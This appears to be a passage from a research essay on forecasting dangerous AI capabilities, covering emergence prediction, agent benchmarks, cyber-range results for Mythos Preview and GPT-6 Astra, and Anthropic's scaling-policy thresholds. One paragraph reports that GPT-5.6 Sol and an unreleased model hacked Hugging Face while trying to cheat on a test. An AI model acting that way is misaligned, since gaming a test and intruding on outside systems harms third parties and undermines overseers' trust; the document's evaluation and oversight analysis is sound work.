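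The researchers tested this on the open OpenLLaMA models. They fine-tuned partly trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter model and predicted the point of emergence for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tasks, the prediction came within 0.1 of the true loss, which was their threshold for success. They then removed the stronger copies to see how early they could still predict emergence. They succeeded using models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (which tests whether sentences are grammatical), and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

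A margin of 0.1 in loss can be wide. For APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the researchers predicted that models built like Llama 2 would begin to succeed at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version, which solved 0.16% of the problems. An error of 0.1 would be two-thirds of that gap. The researchers estimated that reaching the lower loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger model of that kind to check the forecast against.

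The method predicts when an ability begins, but not how high the score will go afterwards. It also predicts the performance of prompted models, while elicitation for a dangerous-capability evaluation may include fine-tuning. The researchers use the finding that a small model can already do the task after fine-tuning only as an input, but it could be the more important result for a safety team. Once several fine-tuned models show some success, the team could extrapolate their scores in the usual way. It would need worked examples of the dangerous task, probably a few hundred at least, and would have to guard the models it trained on them. The researchers warn that fine-tuning may reveal less about agents, which must combine many skills.

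Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that abilities appeared at a smaller scale in their fine-tuning experiments. More recently, developers have begun to run agent tests on models partway through pretraining, sometimes fine-tuning them first.

### Testing base models as agents

A base model is a pretrained model that has had no post-training. It continues text, and may not follow instructions or write commands in the format an agent's software expects. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, address this without changing the model by presenting the task as a log of somebody's work at a computer, with markers around each command and its output. The log opens with the first three steps of another model's attempt, which the researchers checked to make sure they didn't give away the solution. The base model then writes the next step,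 the software carries it out and adds the output to the log, and the process repeats. If the model submits nothing or repeats itself, it gets one hint.

The way a task is presented greatly affects a base model's score. On 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the base model MiMo-V2.5 solved 42% with this format, 28% without the three opening steps, and 15% when the log was in JSON, a stricter data format. A low score from a base model may therefore mean only that the testers chose a poor format.

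Qin and colleagues tested six base models eight times each on SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks and web research. They also tested nine pretraining checkpoints of their own model. That model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10% to 27% during the stage in which they first added records of agents at work and trained it on longer texts. In the second part of that stage alone, the agent score rose by 4.4 points while the average of conventional benchmarks rose by 0.1, so a company tracking only conventional benchmarks would have missed most of that improvement.

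However, the base model's score can help predict its score after post-training only if the two are related. The published results on SWE-bench Verified allow a partial check of whether they are.

| Model | Base model | After the same light fine-tuning | After the developer's own post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1% | 18.7% | – |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.4% | 19.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 21.9% | 24.6% | – |
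| Qwen3.5 35B | 34.2% | 37.5% | 49.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | – | 74.0% |

The four models given the same fine-tuning, on 70,000 examples, ranked in the same order before and after it (a rank correlation of 1.0). This would happen by chance one time in 24, and Qin and colleagues treat the result only as a consistency check. The gains were less regular, at about 12 points for the two weakest models and 3 for the other two.

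The last column is more worrying for a forecaster, because Qwen3.5 35B and MiMo-V2.5 were 3.5 points apart as base models but almost 25 points apart after post-training. The post-trained models used a different agent format, so the comparison is rough, but the format is unlikely to explain most of the gap. A partial explanation is that MiMo's base model submitted no code change in 35% of its attempts, compared with 1.6% for the post-trained version. If those attempts had succeeded as often as the others, the base model would have scored about 58%, so roughly half of MiMo's gain may have come from learning to complete its attempts. A tester who counts such failures could at least see that a base model has a lot of room to improve.

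### Predicting the post-trained score during pretraining

In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) at Meta post-trained a series of checkpoints to learn the relation between the two scores. They were building a 2.5-billion-parameter model for phones and wanted to know when more pretraining would stop improving the finished model. They took a checkpoint every 50,000 steps, applied the same post-training to each, and measured its score on BFCL, a test of how well a model calls software tools.

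They then fitted a linear formula, which they call a readiness predictor, to estimate that score from measurements on the checkpoint before post-training. Its inputs are scores on 20 ordinary benchmarks and a quantity called sampling lift:

sampling lift = (success rate in 16 attempts) − (success rate in 1 attempt)

Lift is the increase in the share of problems a model solves when it gets 16 attempts instead of one, so a model that goes from 30% to 50% has a lift of 20 percentage points. The idea is that post-training can make a model reliable at things it already does occasionally. Both the lift and the benefit of post-training shrank late in pretraining. The coding benchmarks had the most weight of any input in the formula, at 38%.

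Zhao and colleagues fitted the predictor to checkpoints from before step 500,000 and tested it on later ones from the same run. They report that the predictions tracked the measured scores, but they show this only in a plot, without an error or correlation. With one checkpoint every 50,000 steps, they had about nine results to estimate 21 weights. They used ridge regression, which keeps the weights small to limit overfitting, but so few points from a single run are weak evidence that the predictor would work on another model.

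The predictor also assumes that post-training stays the same, but other results from the project show that changing the post-training data can greatly change a model's score. Before the final phase of post-training, two versions of the model scored about the same on competition mathematics. The first, trained on examples in an unsuitable chat format, scored 43.4%. The second, trained with the right format and some solutions written by a stronger model, scored 43.9%. In the final phase, each version learned from the stronger model's judgements of its own answers. The first version's score then fell to 17.1%, while the second's rose to 54.9%. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the pretrained model, because it came from how the researchers had prepared the post-training data.

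### Predicting agent scores from cheaper tests

Even after a model is finished, a company may want to estimate its result on an expensive agent test before running the test. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, do this with 100 questions chosen from 19 cheaper benchmarks. Like Ruan and colleagues, they use scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict scores on harder ones, but they select individual questions instead of combining whole benchmarks.

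The researchers collected the results of 14 finished models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each agent benchmark, they looked for questions on which the models' results correlated with their agent scores, and favoured questions that captured the main differences between models across the whole collection. They then used linear regression to predict a model's agent score from its answers to the chosen questions. To test the method, they left out one model at a time, chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, and predicted the left-out model's score.

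| Agent benchmark | Task | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Web research with tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixing software with the help of images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writing tests that expose bugs | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

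The predictions for SWE-bench Verified have the smallest error but rank the models least accurately. This can happen when models have similar scores, because a guess near the average is then never far wrong but is little help in telling which model is better.

The method costs about a hundredth as much as getting an equally good estimate by running a random part of the agent benchmark. But the researchers tested it by leaving out one model at a time, which is different from predicting a future model. When they predicted Claude Opus 4.5, the regression had been fitted to data that included its successor, Opus 4.6. A company's next model may be stronger than every model in the fit, and Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a new model differs from the old ones. The choice of questions adds to this concern, because 65 of the 100 used to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified involved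 images, while the benchmark's tasks contain only text. These image questions separated the 14 models well, but a developer could improve its model's vision without making it better at fixing software.

### Which forecasts come early enough

The methods become usable at very different times.

| Method | Earliest use | What the researchers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Chess law (Shen and colleagues) | Before the run | Success on puzzles after reinforcement learning |
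| Fine-tuning (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*) | Before the run, from smaller models | The loss at which an ability appears |
| Agent tests of base models (Qin and colleagues) | During pretraining | Nothing directly; they measured current ability |
| Readiness predictor (Zhao and colleagues) | During pretraining | Tool use after post-training |
| Reinforcement-learning curve (Khatri and colleagues) | During reinforcement learning | Success on mathematics problems |
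| PACE (Song and colleagues) | After post-training | Scores on four agent benchmarks |

None of these studies predicted results on a dangerous-capability test. The closest they came was predicting results on software and command-line tasks, which require some of the same skills as hacking.

The two methods that work before a run have the least support at large scale. The evidence for one comes mainly from tiny chess models, and the other has extrapolated to at most about four times the compute of the models it used, whereas OpenAI's HumanEval forecast extrapolated a thousandfold. A company could instead measure how much post-training added to its previous model and assume a similar gain for the next, but that assumption would have failed when OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

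The readiness predictor would be fairly easy to adapt. A company could post-train several checkpoints in the same way, give each an automated hacking test instead of BFCL, and fit the formula to those scores. It could fit a rough formula before the next run by using checkpoints of its previous model. To use that formula, it would still have to predict the new model's benchmark scores.

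## Cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra did far better on tests of hacking ability than the models before them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't release it to the general public, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in the second half of the year. Whether anyone could have predicted these results depends on what data existed before each model and who had that data.

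### How far Mythos Preview lay above the trend

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured the jump with AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of its best models over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. This ratio depends heavily on where the lines join. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the card, growth goes from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times as fast) if the lines join at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.28 times as fast) if they join at Opus 4.6.

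The analysis gets its title from the larger ratio, because two months at 4.28 times the old rate equal about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. It also gives scores read off Anthropic's graph, roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 in February and 161 for Mythos Preview in April. That 8-point gain would have taken about six months at the old rate. The two estimates may differ because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through each model's score.

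By the second reading, the old trend would have put Mythos Preview at about 155.6, more than 5 points too low. On a benchmark where the trend implied a score of 50%, a model 5.4 points better would score about 61% if the benchmark's slope was gentle and 76% if it was steep. A company could tolerate an error of 11 percentage points, but an error of 26 might mean that the model exceeded a limit the company's leaders had set.

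The size of the jump is uncertain. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, so its score has large error bars, and Anthropic warns that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could change it. The apparent speedup also depends on the announcement date. A gain of eight points in two months is three times the old rate, but if Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the gain would have been only twice the old rate.

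Anthropic refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. These refits are in effect backtests, and their errors would be a good guide to how far to trust the trend for the next model, but Anthropic doesn't publish them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. A forecast for "Mythos Preview" could therefore have been right for one version and wrong for the other.

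The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, instead tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that it estimated the doubling time of this length at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trends implied by both estimates.

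AISI estimated the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, at 16 minutes. If that model was on the trend, doubling every 4.7 months would have raised the time horizon to roughly 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, so the suite could no longer measure its limit.

The February estimate of the doubling time changed little when any one model was left out, ranging from 4.1 to 5.0 months. That check shows how consistent the past models' results are with one another, but the next model's results may not fit the same trend. AISI cautions that its curve is not a prediction.

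The Frontier Model Forum took the opposite view, discussing Mythos and GPT-5.5 under the heading "Frontier AI Capabilities Remain on Trend". The disagreement may be partly about which trend to use, since AISI's estimated rate of progress had risen by 70% in the three months before Mythos Preview.

### A research advance that outsiders couldn't see

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, so the company had to find out whether its models had caused the jump. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It won't describe the advance publicly because the details are "research-sensitive", though it told external reviewers more.

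Like the agent forecasts of February 2025, a trend fitted to release dates depends only on the date, so it can't adjust for such an advance. Its slope includes the average effect of all the advances that companies made during the period of the fit, including secret ones, but it can't reflect that a particular company has just found something better than average. Outsiders see the effect only after a model that uses the advance has been tested, which is too late to forecast that model's results.

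Claude Opus 4.7 also shows the weakness of predicting scores from dates. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview, so a trend based on dates would predict nearly the same score for both, but Opus 4.7's score was back in line with the earlier trend.

Larger training runs are another possible cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos Preview took around 10^27 FLOP. The author points out that this roughly fits the long-run growth in training compute, although it could still have been a jump for Anthropic. McCandlish later said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which makes the guess look high, but Mythos Preview could be an exception. Outsiders know neither the run's compute nor the advance, so they couldn't have used either in a forecast. The author, who had written about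 the future pace of AI development shortly before, admits to having "completely failed to anticipate" the jump.

Anthropic was in a better position. It writes that promising ideas must be tested at scale before it can rely on them, so it had probably measured the new method's benefit on smaller runs before using it on a large one. In the invented example from the beginning, suppose the developer finds a method that makes each FLOP as useful as three. The loss of its run at 10^22 FLOP drops from 2.43 to 2.37, which is easy to see, and the predicted hacking score of the run at 10^24 FLOP rises from 51% to 63%. An outsider who knows only the date of the last release would see neither change.

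This works if the advance improves pretraining and helps large models about as much as small ones. If the advance was a new kind of post-training, or helps only models above a certain size, small runs might have shown little of its effect. Anthropic hasn't said which it was, or reported whether it predicted the model's AECI or any of its cyber scores. Even with a good forecast of AECI, Anthropic would have needed a reliable relation between general capability and hacking ability to predict the cyber scores.

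Anthropic also had more time than outsiders. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, it began using an early version internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. From then on, it could measure the model's capabilities while outsiders still had to guess them, but it had already paid for the pretraining.

### Complete failure followed by complete success

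AISI's hardest tests are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out an entire attack by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range that models solved most recently. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses.

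| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

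Suppose a forecaster had known in advance that GPT-5.6 Sol would fail every time, and had tried to fit the usual S-curve. A model with a true success rate of S fails all n attempts with probability (1 − S)^n. This probability is highest when S is zero, so the best-fitting curve is as low as possible at that model's level of capability. Any curve that is still close to zero there fits almost equally well, whether it is about to rise steeply or will stay flat for years, so the slope could be nearly anything.

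A model that succeeds 22% of the time has a 5% chance of failing all 12 attempts. A model that fails all 12 could also have a true success rate of 0.1% or one in a billion. Suppose the next model's log-odds of success are 3 higher. If the old model's true rate was 20%, the new one will succeed 83% of the time. If it was 0.1%, the new one will succeed 2% of the time. Twelve failures are consistent with both rates, and the forecaster also doesn't know that the increase will be 3.

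OpenAI dealt with this in the GPT-4 forecast by giving the small models enough attempts to solve each problem at least once. At a success rate of 0.1%, that takes about a thousand attempts. If each attempt took as much money and time as GPT-6 Astra's median solve, the total would be around $430,000 and 43,000 hours of running time, spread over many copies of the range. A frontier company could afford that for one important test, but if the true rate were one in a billion, it would almost certainly see no successes and couldn't estimate the rate.

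AISI's older ranges couldn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol was to solving Zero Energy. By July, the model could consistently solve The Last Ones, a simulation of a small and weakly defended company network, so it was at the ceiling of that test. It was at the floor of Zero Energy, so that result didn't show how close it was either. A capability index would need an estimate of Zero Energy's difficulty, which has to come from models that sometimes solve it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI can't quantify how much harder the new range is.

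Nobody had even the record of failures in time. AISI built its harder ranges after April, and Zero Energy took five months, so it can hardly have been ready before September. OpenAI was already testing Astra in August, when it announced that preliminary results were too strong to rule out its highest risk rating for cybersecurity, "Critical". It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models one level lower. OpenAI based this warning on tests of the finished or nearly finished model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra's release as a result.

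Unlike outsiders, OpenAI knew that its pretraining loss was falling rapidly in 2026. That was a reason to expect stronger models in general, but not to expect that the next model would always succeed on such a network when the previous one had always failed.

### What partial progress would add

A model that never finishes a range may still get further through it than its predecessor did. In a hypothetical range, a model must pass ten stages in order, it has the same probability of passing each, and a run ends at the first failure.

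| Chance of passing each stage | Average stages passed | Chance of finishing | Expected finishes in 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.6% | 0.1 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 2.8% | 0.3 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 11% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 5.9 | 35% | 4.2 |
| 95% | 7.6 | 60% | 7.2 |

The first three models would probably finish no runs, so the count of finishes would show no progress. The average number of stages completed more than doubles over the same three models, and a forecaster could extend that trend. The table also shows why models can start succeeding on a range abruptly. The chance of finishing is the tenth power of the chance of passing a stage, so a model that improves from 70% to 95% on each stage goes from almost never finishing to usually finishing.

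The Last Ones is a real test of the idea because AISI divided it into 32 steps. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* summarizes results from March 2026 for seven models. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 15.6 steps, six times as many as the best model 18 months earlier. No model had completed all 32, so only the step counts show a trend that can be extrapolated. Extending that trend by two months gives about 17 steps if progress is linear, 18 if it follows an S-curve and 19 if it is exponential.

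*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 runs. The extrapolation would have been 3 to 5 steps too low, or 9 to 16% of the range. This calculation was made after the fact from two points, so it is a weak measure of accuracy. But the extrapolation would have indicated that a model was likely to get more than halfway through the attack, which could not be inferred from the zeros.

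It would have been less useful for predicting the three finishes. Those runs account for 96 of the 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so the other seven averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6 managed. In each run, the model seems to have either got stuck around the middle or finished. That doesn't fit the invented example, where every stage is equally hard. When one step is much harder than the rest, the average can stay level across several models and then jump.

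Partial scores are also easier to combine with other evidence. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Every other model had scored zero on Cooling Tower. Epoch AI couldn't use the Cooling Tower result in its cyber index because AISI had not given the average number of steps completed.

Zero Energy is harder to score in this way because it has no intended route. The Last Ones has a list of steps only because its designers planted one. For Zero Energy, testers would need milestones that they expect any successful attack to reach, such as levels of access, though a model that found an unexpected shortcut might skip several of them. With such milestones, AISI could have seen whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed near the start or near the end. To find a trend, AISI would also have had to test two or three older models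 on the same network.

A large set of separate challenges can also provide intermediate scores. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber suite and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Sol's 15% is a far better starting point for a forecast than a zero, but it would not have led to the right forecast for Zero Energy. Going from 34 to 86 is an increase of 1.24 in log-odds. If Sol's true success rate on Zero Energy had been 20%, near the highest rate consistent with its 12 failures, the same increase would have raised it to 46%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its attempts, so its true rate was almost certainly above 75%. The same improvement in ability raises the score more on a range that requires many successful steps in a row than on a set of separate challenges.

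### Conditions that limit the comparison

The difference between the OpenAI models may be smaller than their scores of 0% and 100% suggest. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Half of GPT-6 Astra's solves took 42.6 hours or longer, so if AISI had stopped every run after 36 hours, that model would have failed at least half of them and the table would show a gradual improvement. AISI has found more generally that raising the limit on run-time compute changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

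Zero Energy results are also hard to compare with those from The Last Ones, because the two networks differ in size, defences and design. A setup error made the networks more alike than AISI intended by giving the models extra access to Zero Energy's internal systems at the start, though no login details. The models therefore began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold, which is where AISI's earlier ranges deliberately begin. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. It has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so there is no comparable score for Mythos Preview or its successors.

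Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network and responding, so the models didn't have to avoid detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, although Thesis9 points out that this gives an attacker fewer ways in as well as less to search. The models had no internet access, which made their task harder. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do. A forecaster who had correctly predicted success under these conditions would still have needed more evidence to say anything about an attack on a defended company.

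### Whether the ability was foreseeable

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The next day, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concluded that the incident was largely foreseeable. The details would have been hard to predict, but expert assessments and several independent benchmarks had already shown that frontier models without safeguards could carry out this kind of attack.

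Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both consistently take over AISI's simulated company network, in attacks that would take human experts several working days. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol found previously unknown vulnerabilities in several real systems and completed 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once. Irregular also found clear limitations against hardened targets, which gave some idea of where Sol's ability ended. These assessments were strong evidence of what the models could do, and anyone who read them and was still surprised had underrated that evidence.

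But the assessments measured models that already existed. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the incident, so its extrapolation distance, in the terms used for scaling laws, was 1. Anyone predicting that Sol could do on a real network what it had done in tests had to judge whether the tests were realistic. Judging that correctly is no evidence that one can predict a model's abilities before its training run, which requires estimating how much better the model will be than any measured so far.

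The unreleased model is a partial exception, since Epoch AI had no scores for it. It was more capable than Sol, so one could safely assume it could do at least what Sol could. A company can and should make the same forecast before any training run, because it gives a minimum level of safeguards to have ready. But the company can't use this forecast to predict an ability that no current model has, such as solving Zero Energy.

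Epoch AI's data also give reason to doubt longer forecasts. The same article reports that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol jumped far above the earlier trend in cyber capabilities, which makes it hard to know when openly available models will catch up. AISI reached the same conclusion that month about the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both organizations were confident about what models could do at the time but declined to extrapolate from them.

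AISI had an expectation about the next generation of models, since it designed the Zero Energy range to remain difficult for some time. Its staff had seen nearly all the evidence that Epoch AI cites, had produced some of it, and had revised their forecasts upward several times that year. After the Astra models solved the range on its first use, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted by Constantin).

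## From a forecast to a decision to train

When AISI underestimated the Astra models, it only had to start building a harder range. A company that underestimates its next model may train something it isn't ready to secure or control. To avoid this, it needs a rule for acting on its forecasts, such as delaying a run until certain safeguards exist. Anthropic published a rule of this kind in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and has been revising it publicly since.

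### Testing after every fourfold increase

The first version of the policy avoided predicting scores. Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and at least every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. To leave a safety margin, the tests were meant to flag a model at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Because this sixfold margin is larger than the fourfold gap between tests, a model that only just passed one round should still be below the dangerous level at the next.

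In the invented example from the beginning, suppose a score of 60% on the hacking test is the threshold for stronger safeguards. On the developer's curve, a model reaches 60% at 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with a sixth of that compute scores 39%, so the developer sets the alarm at 39%.

| Compute (FLOP) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 5.9% | No alarm |
| 4 × 10^22 | 14% | No alarm |
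| 1.6 × 10^23 | 28% | No alarm |
| 6.4 × 10^23 | 45% | Alarm |
| 2.56 × 10^24 | 61% | Above the threshold |

When the alarm goes off at 45%, compute can still grow 3.6-fold before the score reaches 60%. In the worst case, a model passes one test with a score just under 39% and scores about 56% on the next, still below 60%.

The rule still requires some forecasting, because choosing 39% as the alarm level requires knowing roughly how steeply scores rise with compute. On a test like Zero Energy, where one model failed every time and the next always succeeded, there may be no intermediate score at which to set an alarm.

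The margin also lasts less time when progress speeds up. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the policy's 2024 revision, quotes an estimate that effective compute was growing 35-fold a year, including an informal allowance of threefold for post-training. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes a little under five months, and the sixfold margin lasts six. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow about 1,200-fold (35²) a year. A fourfold increase would then take about ten weeks, so the company would have to test that often, and the margin would last three months.

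### How the rule changed

Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but measured it in the areas relevant to each risk. It lengthened the interval for post-training improvements from three months to six. It also called for informal forecasts from staff of whether more training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next full round of tests, but it didn't require a number.

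The consequences mostly concerned models that already existed. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. If the model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic first had to put the required safeguards in place and carry out a further assessment.

Anthropic (2026) announced a more thorough revision, version 3.0, in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, describes it as a move away from "hard commitments".

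The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that responsible developers could otherwise lose the ability to do safety research.

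Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) is built around a safety roadmap and periodic risk reports, so the timing of assessments depends more on the calendar than on compute. The second risk report, published in August, covered February to July 2026. A bad result could have stopped a training run under the 2023 rule, but under the newer versions a bad result or a worrying forecast mainly leads Anthropic to publish an argument about risk and carry out the measures it has planned.

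### A threshold for faster progress

An earlier version of the policy, archived in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, set the threshold for accelerated AI research at a model that could fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". After readers found the wording in version 3.0 unclear, Anthropic published a clearer definition in April 2026. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July, according to Anthropic's list of revisions.

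*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the current definition of the threshold, which a company can reach in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline. The baselines are the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

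Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so the two growth rates add. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four without buying compute any faster, algorithms would have to contribute three units, three times as much as before. If algorithms contributed two units at the start, doubling the total from three to six would require five units from them, 2.5 times as much.

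Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally. Under this assumption, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. The requirement rises as the easier ideas run out, perhaps to about ten times as much. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. The similarity between the two figures is suggestive, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

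Ordinary tests provide little evidence about this threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests by the February 2026 risk report, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, reports that the best task-based tests had again reached their limit by August. A forecast of the score on such a test would have been easy to make but no help in deciding whether to train the model.

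### METR's review

Anthropic wrote in the August report that its leading indicators pointed to a less than twofold speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

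METR had read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private report and concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration. No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

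On the same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic's progress up to October. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. In the main analysis, Anthropic's capability index, AECI, rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The interval around that estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later increase look larger.

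Anthropic's unreleased models affected the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in capability with Mythos Preview and an unchanged rate of progress. Including the internal models makes a lasting change in the rate more likely. The same article reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x during the year.

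METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. It thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. The 80% figure was a subjective and very uncertain estimate. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

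### The announcement of 10 November

Anthropic changed its account twice in about two weeks, in successive versions of the prospectus for its stock market listing. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that the model did not meet the threshold, though this assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model, while the prospectus is about the pace of progress across the whole series.

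This is the clearest case so far of a company acting on a forecast about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic combined its recent rate of progress with its expectations of future models and judged that the pace would be at least twice the baseline. Unlike the forecasts in the earlier sections, this one didn't come from fitting a scaling law to a test score and extending it to a planned run. Anthropic didn't name the models, and it didn't give a date or the size of the speed-up it expected from them.

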